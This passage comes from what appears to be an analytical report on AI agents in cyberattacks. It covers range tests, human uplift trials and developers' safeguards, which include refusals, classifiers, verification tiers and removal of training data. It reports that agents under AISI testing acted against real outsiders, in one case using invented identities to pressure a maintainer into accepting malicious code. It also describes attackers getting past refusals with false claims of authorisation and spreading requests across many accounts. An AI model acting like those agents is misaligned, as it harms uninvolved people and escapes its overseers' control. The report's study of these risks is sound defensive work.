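The test results are consistent with how people and agents divided the work in earlier campaigns. GTG-1002 used agents for long stretches in September 2025, but people approved the most important steps. Months later, the best model on The Last Ones completed an average of fewer than ten of the 32 steps at the lower budget. Reports of attacks without a person in the loop followed in the summer and autumn of 2026, after models had begun to complete whole ranges. The timing is only suggestive, since the attackers may have used weaker models than the ones AISI tested.

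The success rates are much harder to reconcile. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on a hardened network, while the agents in the Cairn campaign against online shops succeeded in an estimated 10 percent of projects. The Cairn agents used different models and had to get in from outside. They probably also spent less on each target, about $5 by Snorre's rough estimate, compared with a median of $168 on Zero Energy.

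An attacker who wants as many victims as possible has good reason to spend so little on each target. If progress is log-linear, spending ten times as much on one target buys a few more steps, while spending that money on ten times as many similar targets should produce about ten times as many victims. This would favour broad campaigns against easy targets, such as the attacks on firewalls and shops. A spy who needs access to one particular ministry cannot switch to easier targets, and $429 is a trivial sum for a state. Results on hardened ranges are therefore more relevant to espionage than to most crime.

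Agents in tests generate a lot of activity that defenders could detect, but Check Point Research found that victims' own defences had not exposed any of the AI-run operations it documented in the spring. Attacks that leave obvious traces can still succeed if nobody looks for them. A test range without defenders may therefore resemble many small organisations more closely than its critics assume.

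Range tests also concentrate on lateral movement, a stage that most known misuse never reached. Every multi-machine range requires it, but only 6.5 percent of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for it. But the tests measure success more reliably than many campaign reports can. Liu and colleagues checked each machine for evidence that the agent had taken it over, so successes the agent invented did not count. By contrast, much of the count of breached shops comes from the attacking agents' own records.

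### Tests that affected outsiders

In late July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

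AISI found no resulting harm. It notified the people affected and worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Judging by the numbers, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate isn't reliable, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents used accounts and material that an earlier one had left. AISI couldn't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

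Other testers had similar problems, one of which was the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. OpenAI later said that its then-unreleased Astra model was not involved in that attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's own incident, which involved several customers. Irregular found no evidence that the customers' systems were breached or their data leaked, and it called for the field to discuss common standards for such tests.

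AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter controls.

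## How much agents add to what people can do

Tests on practice networks show what an agent can do alone, but measuring uplift also requires results from people who work without one.

### The comparison that uplift requires

A fair test of how much an agent adds would randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without one against the same targets. Both groups would keep their ordinary security tools. Attackers without AI still have scanners and password crackers, so withholding these from the control group would overstate the agent's effect by including work that free software already does.

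Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high as the human-only teams' overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5 percent. Part of the overall gap may reflect the teams' own ability, because nobody assigned the agents at random and a team that can set one up is probably more skilled than average. Comparing only the best teams removes some of that difference in skill.

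Few controlled trials exist, and most gave people a chatbot or other limited AI help. The one that used a coding agent recruited experienced testers. No published trial appears to have compared novices with and without an agent.

Novices in uplift studies can have more technical skill than most of the public. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early uplift study of Meta's Llama 3 model with 62 of the company's employees. Half were offensive-security experts and the other half counted as novices, but even the novices had to be familiar with a Linux terminal.

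### Novices with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. From September 2025 to January 2026, the trial compared equal groups with and without AI, drawn from 157 novices and more technical participants. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The effects on complete attacks were generally not statistically significant.

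A trial of this size measures an 18-point difference poorly. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 20 percent of those without it finished, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to almost 38 points. That range would include both no uplift and a near tripling of the success rate.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Because the comparison excludes participants who failed, it would understate AI's effect on speed if AI helped slow participants finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on.

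Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to help more by giving people the basic skills or motivation to continue than by helping with every later step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and about one in five needed three or more follow-ups.

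*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a modest benefit from AI-written code. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either AI-written code or only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. A separate analysis of the eight tasks estimated a 59 percent probability that a person with the code would outperform one without it, but the interval of 46 to 72 percent includes 50 percent, which would mean no effect.

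Weaker participants closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement could be due to chance. If the researchers identified weaker participants by their results without the code, some of them had scored below their usual level and would have improved anyway.

The clearest gain for novices is in reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges each, with AI help on one chosen at random. The help roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the model's false claims sometimes misled them when they looked for flaws. Attackers use reverse engineering to find flaws, but it is only one part of an intrusion, and these novices already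 had some experience using AI for it.

In April 2026, RAND reran its challenges with Claude Code and the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. In one case, a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

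RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what its participants had almost never managed. That is a strong inference, because people with and without 2025 chatbots had failed the same challenges. But RAND did not recruit new novices, so it did not measure how many would install the agent correctly, keep it on task or recover when it stalled. RAND also changed both the model and how it was used, so the improvement can't be attributed to agents alone.

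### Experienced testers with an agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, came closest to the ideal comparison. They matched 40 penetration testers in pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Both testers had the same standard testing software and eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network.

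| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median valid findings | 14 | 2 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Reported findings that reviewers rejected | 105 of 411 (26%) | 27 of 139 (19%) |
| People who tested systems outside the agreed scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the agent made more valid findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, so a few exceptional testers do not explain the difference. All 40 people broke into the internet-facing part of the network. The agent made the most difference further inside, where it raised the share of people who got through by 50 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing).

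The size of the gain may depend heavily on this network. Of the 13 people who got inside with the agent's help, 12 did so through the same application, and the agent might help much less on a network without it. Two people working without AI got in through a gateway that nobody with the agent managed to exploit. The group without AI also made 16 findings that the group with the agent missed, 11 of them high or critical in severity.

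The control group may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 95 percent of 167 people with testing experience had used AI tools for testing in the previous year. If the trial's participants had similar habits, those without AI were working without a tool they were used to and may have done worse than testers who had never relied on it.

People with the agent intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes per person. Some of these interventions decided the outcome. When the model's output indicated that no options were left, one participant told it to search more widely, and the model found a way into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

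Using AI models cost about 5 percent of what the participants were paid, or roughly $7.50 per participant, but reviewers had almost three times as many reports to check. This extra work falls mainly on legitimate testers, who have to give clients accurate reports and stay within the agreed scope. Criminals have no agreed scope and may need only one of the agent's findings to be real.

### Agents beside professionals

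*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents separately on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The study compared their results over ten hours, scoring valid findings by difficulty and severity. The researchers' own agent framework, ARTEMIS, came second overall when it used a mixture of models, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh.

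The best-known results of the study by Lin and colleagues, second place and a cost of $18 an hour, come from different versions of the agent. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 they give for a professional. The table assumes ten paid hours for everyone.

| | Valid findings | False reports | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average professional | 6.9 | 0.2 | $60 | $87 |
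| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 2 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | $18 | $30 |

These costs leave out human supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, and someone had to check their reports. Seven of the 22 reports from the two ARTEMIS versions were false, compared with 2 of 71 from the professionals. The ranking depends on how the researchers weighted difficulty. One professional had 13 valid findings but ranked below the ARTEMIS version that had 9, because the professional's findings were less technically complex.

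People did better than ARTEMIS with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely, but ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported minor faults and moved on. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones. The best professionals were more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that recognising a promising weakness was harder for it than exploiting one.

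ARTEMIS used the command line to get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers could not open it. The agent could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

Ten people are too few for a reliable ranking. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The agents used 2025 models, so current agents may not have the same weaknesses.

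Yu and colleagues also ran their agent once on its own. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the internal network. This was one run of one model, and AISI has seen other models complete whole practice networks unaided. Still, the result shows that the number of findings can be a poor guide to how far an attacker would get.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares people and autonomous agents on the same reverse engineering tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest in which autonomous agents attempted the same challenges as people working with AI. Comparing the two groups in the contest shows what people add to AI, which is the reverse of uplift.

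### Why matching a professional differs from helping a novice

An agent that matches a professional may be able to replace some of the professional's labour, but that doesn't show what a novice could do with it. Security researchers built and supervised ARTEMIS, and they could tell which of its reports were false. A novice might not be able to get it running, and could waste hours on a login that it had wrongly reported as working.

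Novices can also benefit from AI that is far below professional level, so an agent's rank against professionals can fail to predict how much it helps people. In the reverse-engineering study, AI help doubled novices' rate of understanding but did little for experts. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 13 of 20 people reached the internal network with the agent, compared with 3 of 20 without it, even though the agent failed to reach it alone.

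An agent that only matches a professional can still help a skilled attacker, who could run ten copies to test ten networks at once. At $18 an hour each, ten copies of the cheaper ARTEMIS version would cost about as much as three professionals. Someone would still have to weed out the false reports.

### Speed, scale, depth and required skill

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Required skill should be a fourth measure, because an agent can speed up an expert's work without enabling a beginner to do it.

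| Dimension | What AI changes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same work takes less time | Experienced testers made 2.7 times as many valid findings in eight hours |
| Scale | One attacker can pursue more targets | Campaign records and running costs, but no controlled trial |
| Depth | An attacker gets further into each network | 13 of 20 testers reached the internal network with an agent, and 3 of 20 without |
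| Required skill | Less skilled people can succeed | Modest or uncertain gains with chatbots and AI-written code; no trial of novices with agents |

The trials did not test how many organisations one person could attack at once, so the evidence on scale comes from individual cases. In one, according to Anthropic, a criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by adapting one method slightly for each, though a script might have done the same.

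*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* offers a way to combine these effects. It separates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success causes. Multiplying the four gives

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Lower skill requirements can add attackers, speed and scale can add attempts, and depth can increase the harm from each success. Because these factors multiply, expected harm would be about five times as high if AI raised all four factors by half. The paper's estimates come from human experts and language models simulating experts, so they can't replace trials.

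### Whether agents remove the skill barrier

Anthropic makes the strongest claim, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It points to a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom sustained a campaign that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. According to RAND, amateurs used to depend on attack code written by someone more skilled, even for known flaws, but an agent can now write and run that code on request. RAND therefore considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

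The main objection is that many victims were easy to break into anyway. Most of the intrusions in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases began with compromised credentials, and logging in with a working password doesn't require AI. In the CSIS article, Lim cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90 percent of its investigations. Attackers who needed AI's help to break into such poorly protected victims were probably not very skilled.

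This objection is convincing for the first break-in but weaker for what follows. A stolen password doesn't tell an intruder where the valuable data is or how to reach other systems. In Yu and colleagues' trial, all the experienced testers could get past the network's outer edge without AI, and the large difference appeared after that. The firewall attacker also struggled once inside better-protected networks.

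Lim also argues that attackers of middling ability gain the most, because beginners often can't recognise a model's mistakes. In the trials with narrow, well-defined tasks, however, the weakest participants tended to gain most, but they did not have to manage an agent. In NeuroGrid, where participants did, some of the weaker AI teams were 12.5 percent slower and got stuck in unproductive loops. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) likewise reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Those teams were not assigned at random, so this is only suggestive, but directing an agent may be a skill that beginners lack.

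Better agents should need less direction. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges with simple prompts because it could correct enough of its own errors, and the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case broke into at least 14 companies using vague prompts. Anthropic still expects the software that attackers build around a model to distinguish the most dangerous ones. Building that software also takes skill, although public frameworks now provide some of what is needed.

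The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Agents have greatly reduced the technical skill needed to exploit known weaknesses in undefended systems, and they can help experienced people get much deeper into a network. No one has tested whether a beginner can use an agent to run a whole campaign against a well-defended organisation. RAND could partly answer this by repeating its 2025 trial with new novices and a current agent, since it already has the challenges and the results from people who worked without AI.

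## Safeguards run by model developers

The companies that run the most capable models can decide which requests those models answer, and for whom. They train models to refuse, screen requests automatically, ban accounts, remove attack material from training data and reserve some abilities for verified defenders. Most of these safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's servers, and several also depend on account holders being who they appear to be.

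### Refusals and classifiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two safeguards on a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It also ran misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that flag or block harmful requests. Unlike trained refusals, classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can relax them for one customer without retraining it.

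Six months later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for defenders, and its Blue tier removes the automatic screening from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
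| GPT-5.6 Sol without the screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved defenders | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved defenders | 95.0% |

Switching off the screening classifiers made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused 98 percent of the requests. The classifiers may do more against milder requests, or against disguised ones that the model fails to recognise. Training can remove refusals as well as add them, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber.

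Refusals look much weaker in attackers' logs than in OpenAI's published examples. In the OALABS case, Claude and Codex blocked the attacker less than once per 100 sessions. However, those models were older, and the attacker made vague requests over many steps, while OpenAI's examples are single, direct requests. Attackers have also defeated refusals by falsely claiming to be authorised testers, including in the 2025 espionage campaign. A model cannot check such a claim with the target's owner.

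Developers have since put stricter blocking on their strongest models. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic blocks individual requests for prohibited activities, such as ransomware development, in real time, and sends customers with dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do, to a verification programme. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the rating means the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, ordinary users could have the model review code but not create exploits.

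Under a blanket block, a false claim of permission gains an attacker nothing. A true claim gains a tester nothing either.

### Judging a campaign instead of a request

It can be hard to tell whether a request is defensive or malicious. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack its users. Each later step can be just as ambiguous.

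A developer can learn more by considering many steps together. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send security requests is an attacker, and each suspicious step is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a tester. After *n* such steps,

$$\text{odds of an attacker} = \frac{1}{999} \times 2^n$$

After one step, the chance that the person is an attacker is 0.2 percent, so blocking them then would almost always stop a legitimate user. After ten steps, the chance is 51 percent. That would justify having an investigator look at the account, though nearly half of the people flagged would be innocent.

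The calculation is too optimistic because it treats each step as separate evidence. Authorised testers also scan networks, exploit flaws and move to other machines, so seeing all three is little more evidence of an attack than seeing one. Behaviour that is rare among testers, such as asking how much a victim might pay, is more useful evidence. Requests of this kind drew most of the blocks in the OALABS case, but by then the attacker already had the data. The number of unrelated targets can be visible earlier. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, though a large testing firm may have as many clients.

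Guru and colleagues report that in June 2026 Anthropic was developing signals based on how attackers chain techniques together, because the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to the risk they pose. The signals include long autonomous runs, changes of direction chosen by the AI, and the use of tools through MCP servers. They will also pick up many legitimate users, since programmers run agents unattended every day and authorised testers use public frameworks such as Cairn. Automation is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless something else about the activity is suspicious.

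Connecting sessions also requires a developer to keep customers' data and have people review it, and Anthropic's verification programme requires both by default. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service for running different companies' models, could not join because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated flags. Even complete records from one developer can leave out much of a campaign. The attacker in the Mexican case planned the intrusion with Claude and processed the stolen data with GPT models, so Anthropic and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence.

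### What a ban achieves

Banning an account stops further use of the model through it, but doesn't recover stolen data or disable software the model has already written. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. This was not an intrusion campaign, but an attacker who has an agent write a scanner could also keep using it after a ban.

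Attackers can also spread their activity over many accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of relaying almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days to copy the model's abilities. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would look like light use if each were judged alone. Anthropic still found the network, so it can evidently connect related accounts. An intrusion needs far fewer requests than this kind of copying, and a smaller network might be harder to notice.

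Anthropic used its study of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers, and it shares information with other companies and governments. An attacker who opens a new account after a ban may therefore face better detection.

### Access for verified defenders

Anthropic first tried restricting access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to a group of large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. The company offered participants up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source projects.

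By June, the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved Project Glasswing's members into the highest tier of its broader Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI opened its programme to more people than Anthropic did from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to offer wide access, but require more verification for stronger tools, with Anthropic's programme for a small group of organisations. The two programmes have since become quite similar.

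| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
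| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and advanced research into flaws |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an individual to have a paid plan and a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

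Anthropic blocks fewer requests from approved customers on its Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, but it still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on an organisation's own systems. Testing a client's systems requires separate approval.

OpenAI says individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Approval takes effect only when the customer switches the programme on. Blue then reduces refusals on several general models, though GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red. Red adds models trained for security work, the newest of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or build it into products for their own customers.

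These programmes check who a customer is much more thoroughly than what the customer does. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access will depend on knowing the user, the target and whether the work is authorised. Identity documents establish only the first. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the customer's word for this.

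A record of legitimate security research can also be misleading. One attacker in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had done legitimate research for the same companies. Anthropic admits bug-bounty hunters to Defense Access, so it can't rely on a bug-bounty record alone.

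### Why no attacks appeared on Fable or Mythos

All the intrusion cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. There were no known attacks on the two restricted model families, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, but this has different implications for each family.

Very few customers could use Mythos. Suppose one ordinary customer in 1,000 used a model for attacks, and neither vetting nor blocking made any difference. A group of 200 customers would still have an 82 percent chance of containing no attacker. The comparison is rough because organisations have many users, but the absence of known attacks using Mythos is weak evidence that its safeguards work. There was also limited time for misuse, since partners got access only in April and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later period when Mythos 5 was unavailable.

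Fable is more informative because ordinary customers can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 made the model widely available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Attackers could have tried it, and the blocking plausibly explains why none is known to have succeeded. But Fable 5 was released partway through the reporting period, and attackers it blocked could switch to Opus. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says that a later version, Fable 5.1, declines high-risk security requests or automatically passes them to Opus models. If Fable 5 also passed requests to Opus, Anthropic's records may list some attacks that began on Fable as misuse of Opus.

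Anthropic may also have missed attacks. Some organisations are exempt from its data-retention rules for Fable and Mythos, which leaves investigators less to examine. One case outside the cyber category involved illicit distillation of a Fable or Mythos model, which means covertly collecting the model's outputs to train a competitor. At least one malicious person or company therefore had access to one of these models.

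A failed attack provides better evidence that the access restrictions work. The criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none of them worked. The restrictions therefore withstood one determined attacker, but the attempts didn't test the classifiers, which matter only after someone has gained access.

### Stolen and resold access

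GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal with two agent systems, broke into hotel-booking and financial companies, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then targeted AI companies. At one, the criminal tricked an automated testing system into revealing API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill that use to an account. The criminal used the keys, which worked with several developers' models, to continue attacking that company and to attack others.

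A stolen key is worth money on its own and lets an attacker run agents at the victim's expense. It also makes the attacker's requests look like the victim's, so the developer's identity checks would point to a real customer who had done nothing wrong. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, and the French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys throughout. Anthropic says the keys came from customers' systems and that the attackers never broke into its own.

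Some criminals collect API keys that companies have accidentally published in code or mobile apps, and sell them to brokers. Fraudulent resellers then offer cheap access to the models and replace each key when it stops working, so buyers never have to give the developer a name.

The resellers may also cheat their buyers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. An attack carried out with those credentials could therefore appear to come from the customer.

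The verification programmes try to limit how long a stolen credential is useful. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. With weekly replacement, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, and the three-week use of one key would have been impossible. Replacing keys doesn't help if the thief still controls the customer's computer. Some of the malicious programs Anthropic found kept sending new credentials to the attacker after the victim had replaced the old ones. OpenAI's physical security keys make it harder to sign in from elsewhere with a stolen password, but they don't help once someone is already signed in on an infected machine.

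Stricter vetting also makes verified accounts more valuable to steal. An attacker who takes over an ordinary account gets a model that refuses most exploit requests, while a Daybreak Red account may give access to one that completes 95 percent of them. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. The limits of 75 and 25 users on its higher tiers reduce the number of people whose credentials a thief could use.

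### Removing attack material from training

Identity checks and bans don't work for an open-weight model, because people can run it without an account, and the developer can't recall it once they have downloaded it. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company released its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

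For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed the security material from both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

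It then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program, and had three attempts to take control of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
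| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks that it failed. But K3.1 Pro without the removal scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so Moonshot took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the ability apparently came from better programming skill, which is hard to remove without making the model worse for ordinary users.

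Allowing repeated attempts also makes the effect look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, success rates of 90.5 and 81 percent within three attempts would mean about 54 and 43 percent per attempt. An attacker who tried ten times would see an even smaller difference. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on security material, much of which is public. Moonshot's test doesn't measure how much of the lost ability this would restore.

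Moonshot aimed to keep its open-weight model from adding to what attackers could already do, not to make it harmless. It succeeded on this test, where K3.1 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's model, which is also open and which it would have beaten without the data removal. The released version still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's practice networks. Data removal therefore slowed the spread of hacking ability slightly, but it also hurt defenders, and Moonshot didn't measure by how much.

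### Defenders who are shut out

Many security professionals object that these safeguards obstruct them more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, as the OALABS researchers did with Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that its screening can block legitimate work, and Anthropic warns that even approved customers may have requests blocked.

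Vetting can also favour people who are already established. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later, and suggests that approval depends on public work tied to a specific organisation. An equally honest student or new freelancer may have no conference talks or company to show. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country an organisation works in, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

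Individuals can't apply for the upper tiers at either company. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, individual approval would raise the completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent. The test understates Blue's value because Blue is meant for other defensive work, but a lone researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable gets little from it. Small companies could also be at a disadvantage, because many hire outside testers, and Anthropic requires those testers to get approval for client work.

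The companies reply that most defensive work doesn't need special access, because their ordinary models can review code and help repair known flaws. Anthropic also argues that a defender can benefit from a model without controlling it. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This suits a company that wants safer software, but is less useful to a tester who has to show a sceptical client that an intruder could reach the payroll database.

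Critics also question the motives behind the restrictions. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* objects that a few leading companies present open models as a danger and their own guarded models as the defence, a view that helps sell guarded models. These companies do have a commercial interest, but that doesn't settle whether open models are dangerous, and Moonshot chose to weaken one of its open models even though it sells them.

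The strongest argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Project Glasswing's partners could use Mythos to look for flaws for months before attackers could download a similar model. That advantage shrinks once a comparable open-weight model is available, because a capable attacker can switch to it, while a company's security team may not be allowed to. Blocking still has some value then, since many attackers keep using Claude and Codex, where developers can detect them. But refusing legitimate requests becomes harder to justify when people can get the same help from a model they can download.

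## Safeguards on tools and networks

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's developer can act on the software that connects a model to security tools, on the supply of that software, or on the network under attack. A testing firm wants the limits built into its own agent's software to hold, but an attacker who owns the agent, the tool server and the computer they run on can remove all such limits.

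### An authorised test

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives example terms under which a client might let a security firm test its websites with an agent. The agent may test every site under the client's domain name, but it may use only two kinds of web request, both of which normally just read information. It may not open files or start programs on its own computer. It may send at most 10,000 requests and may send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

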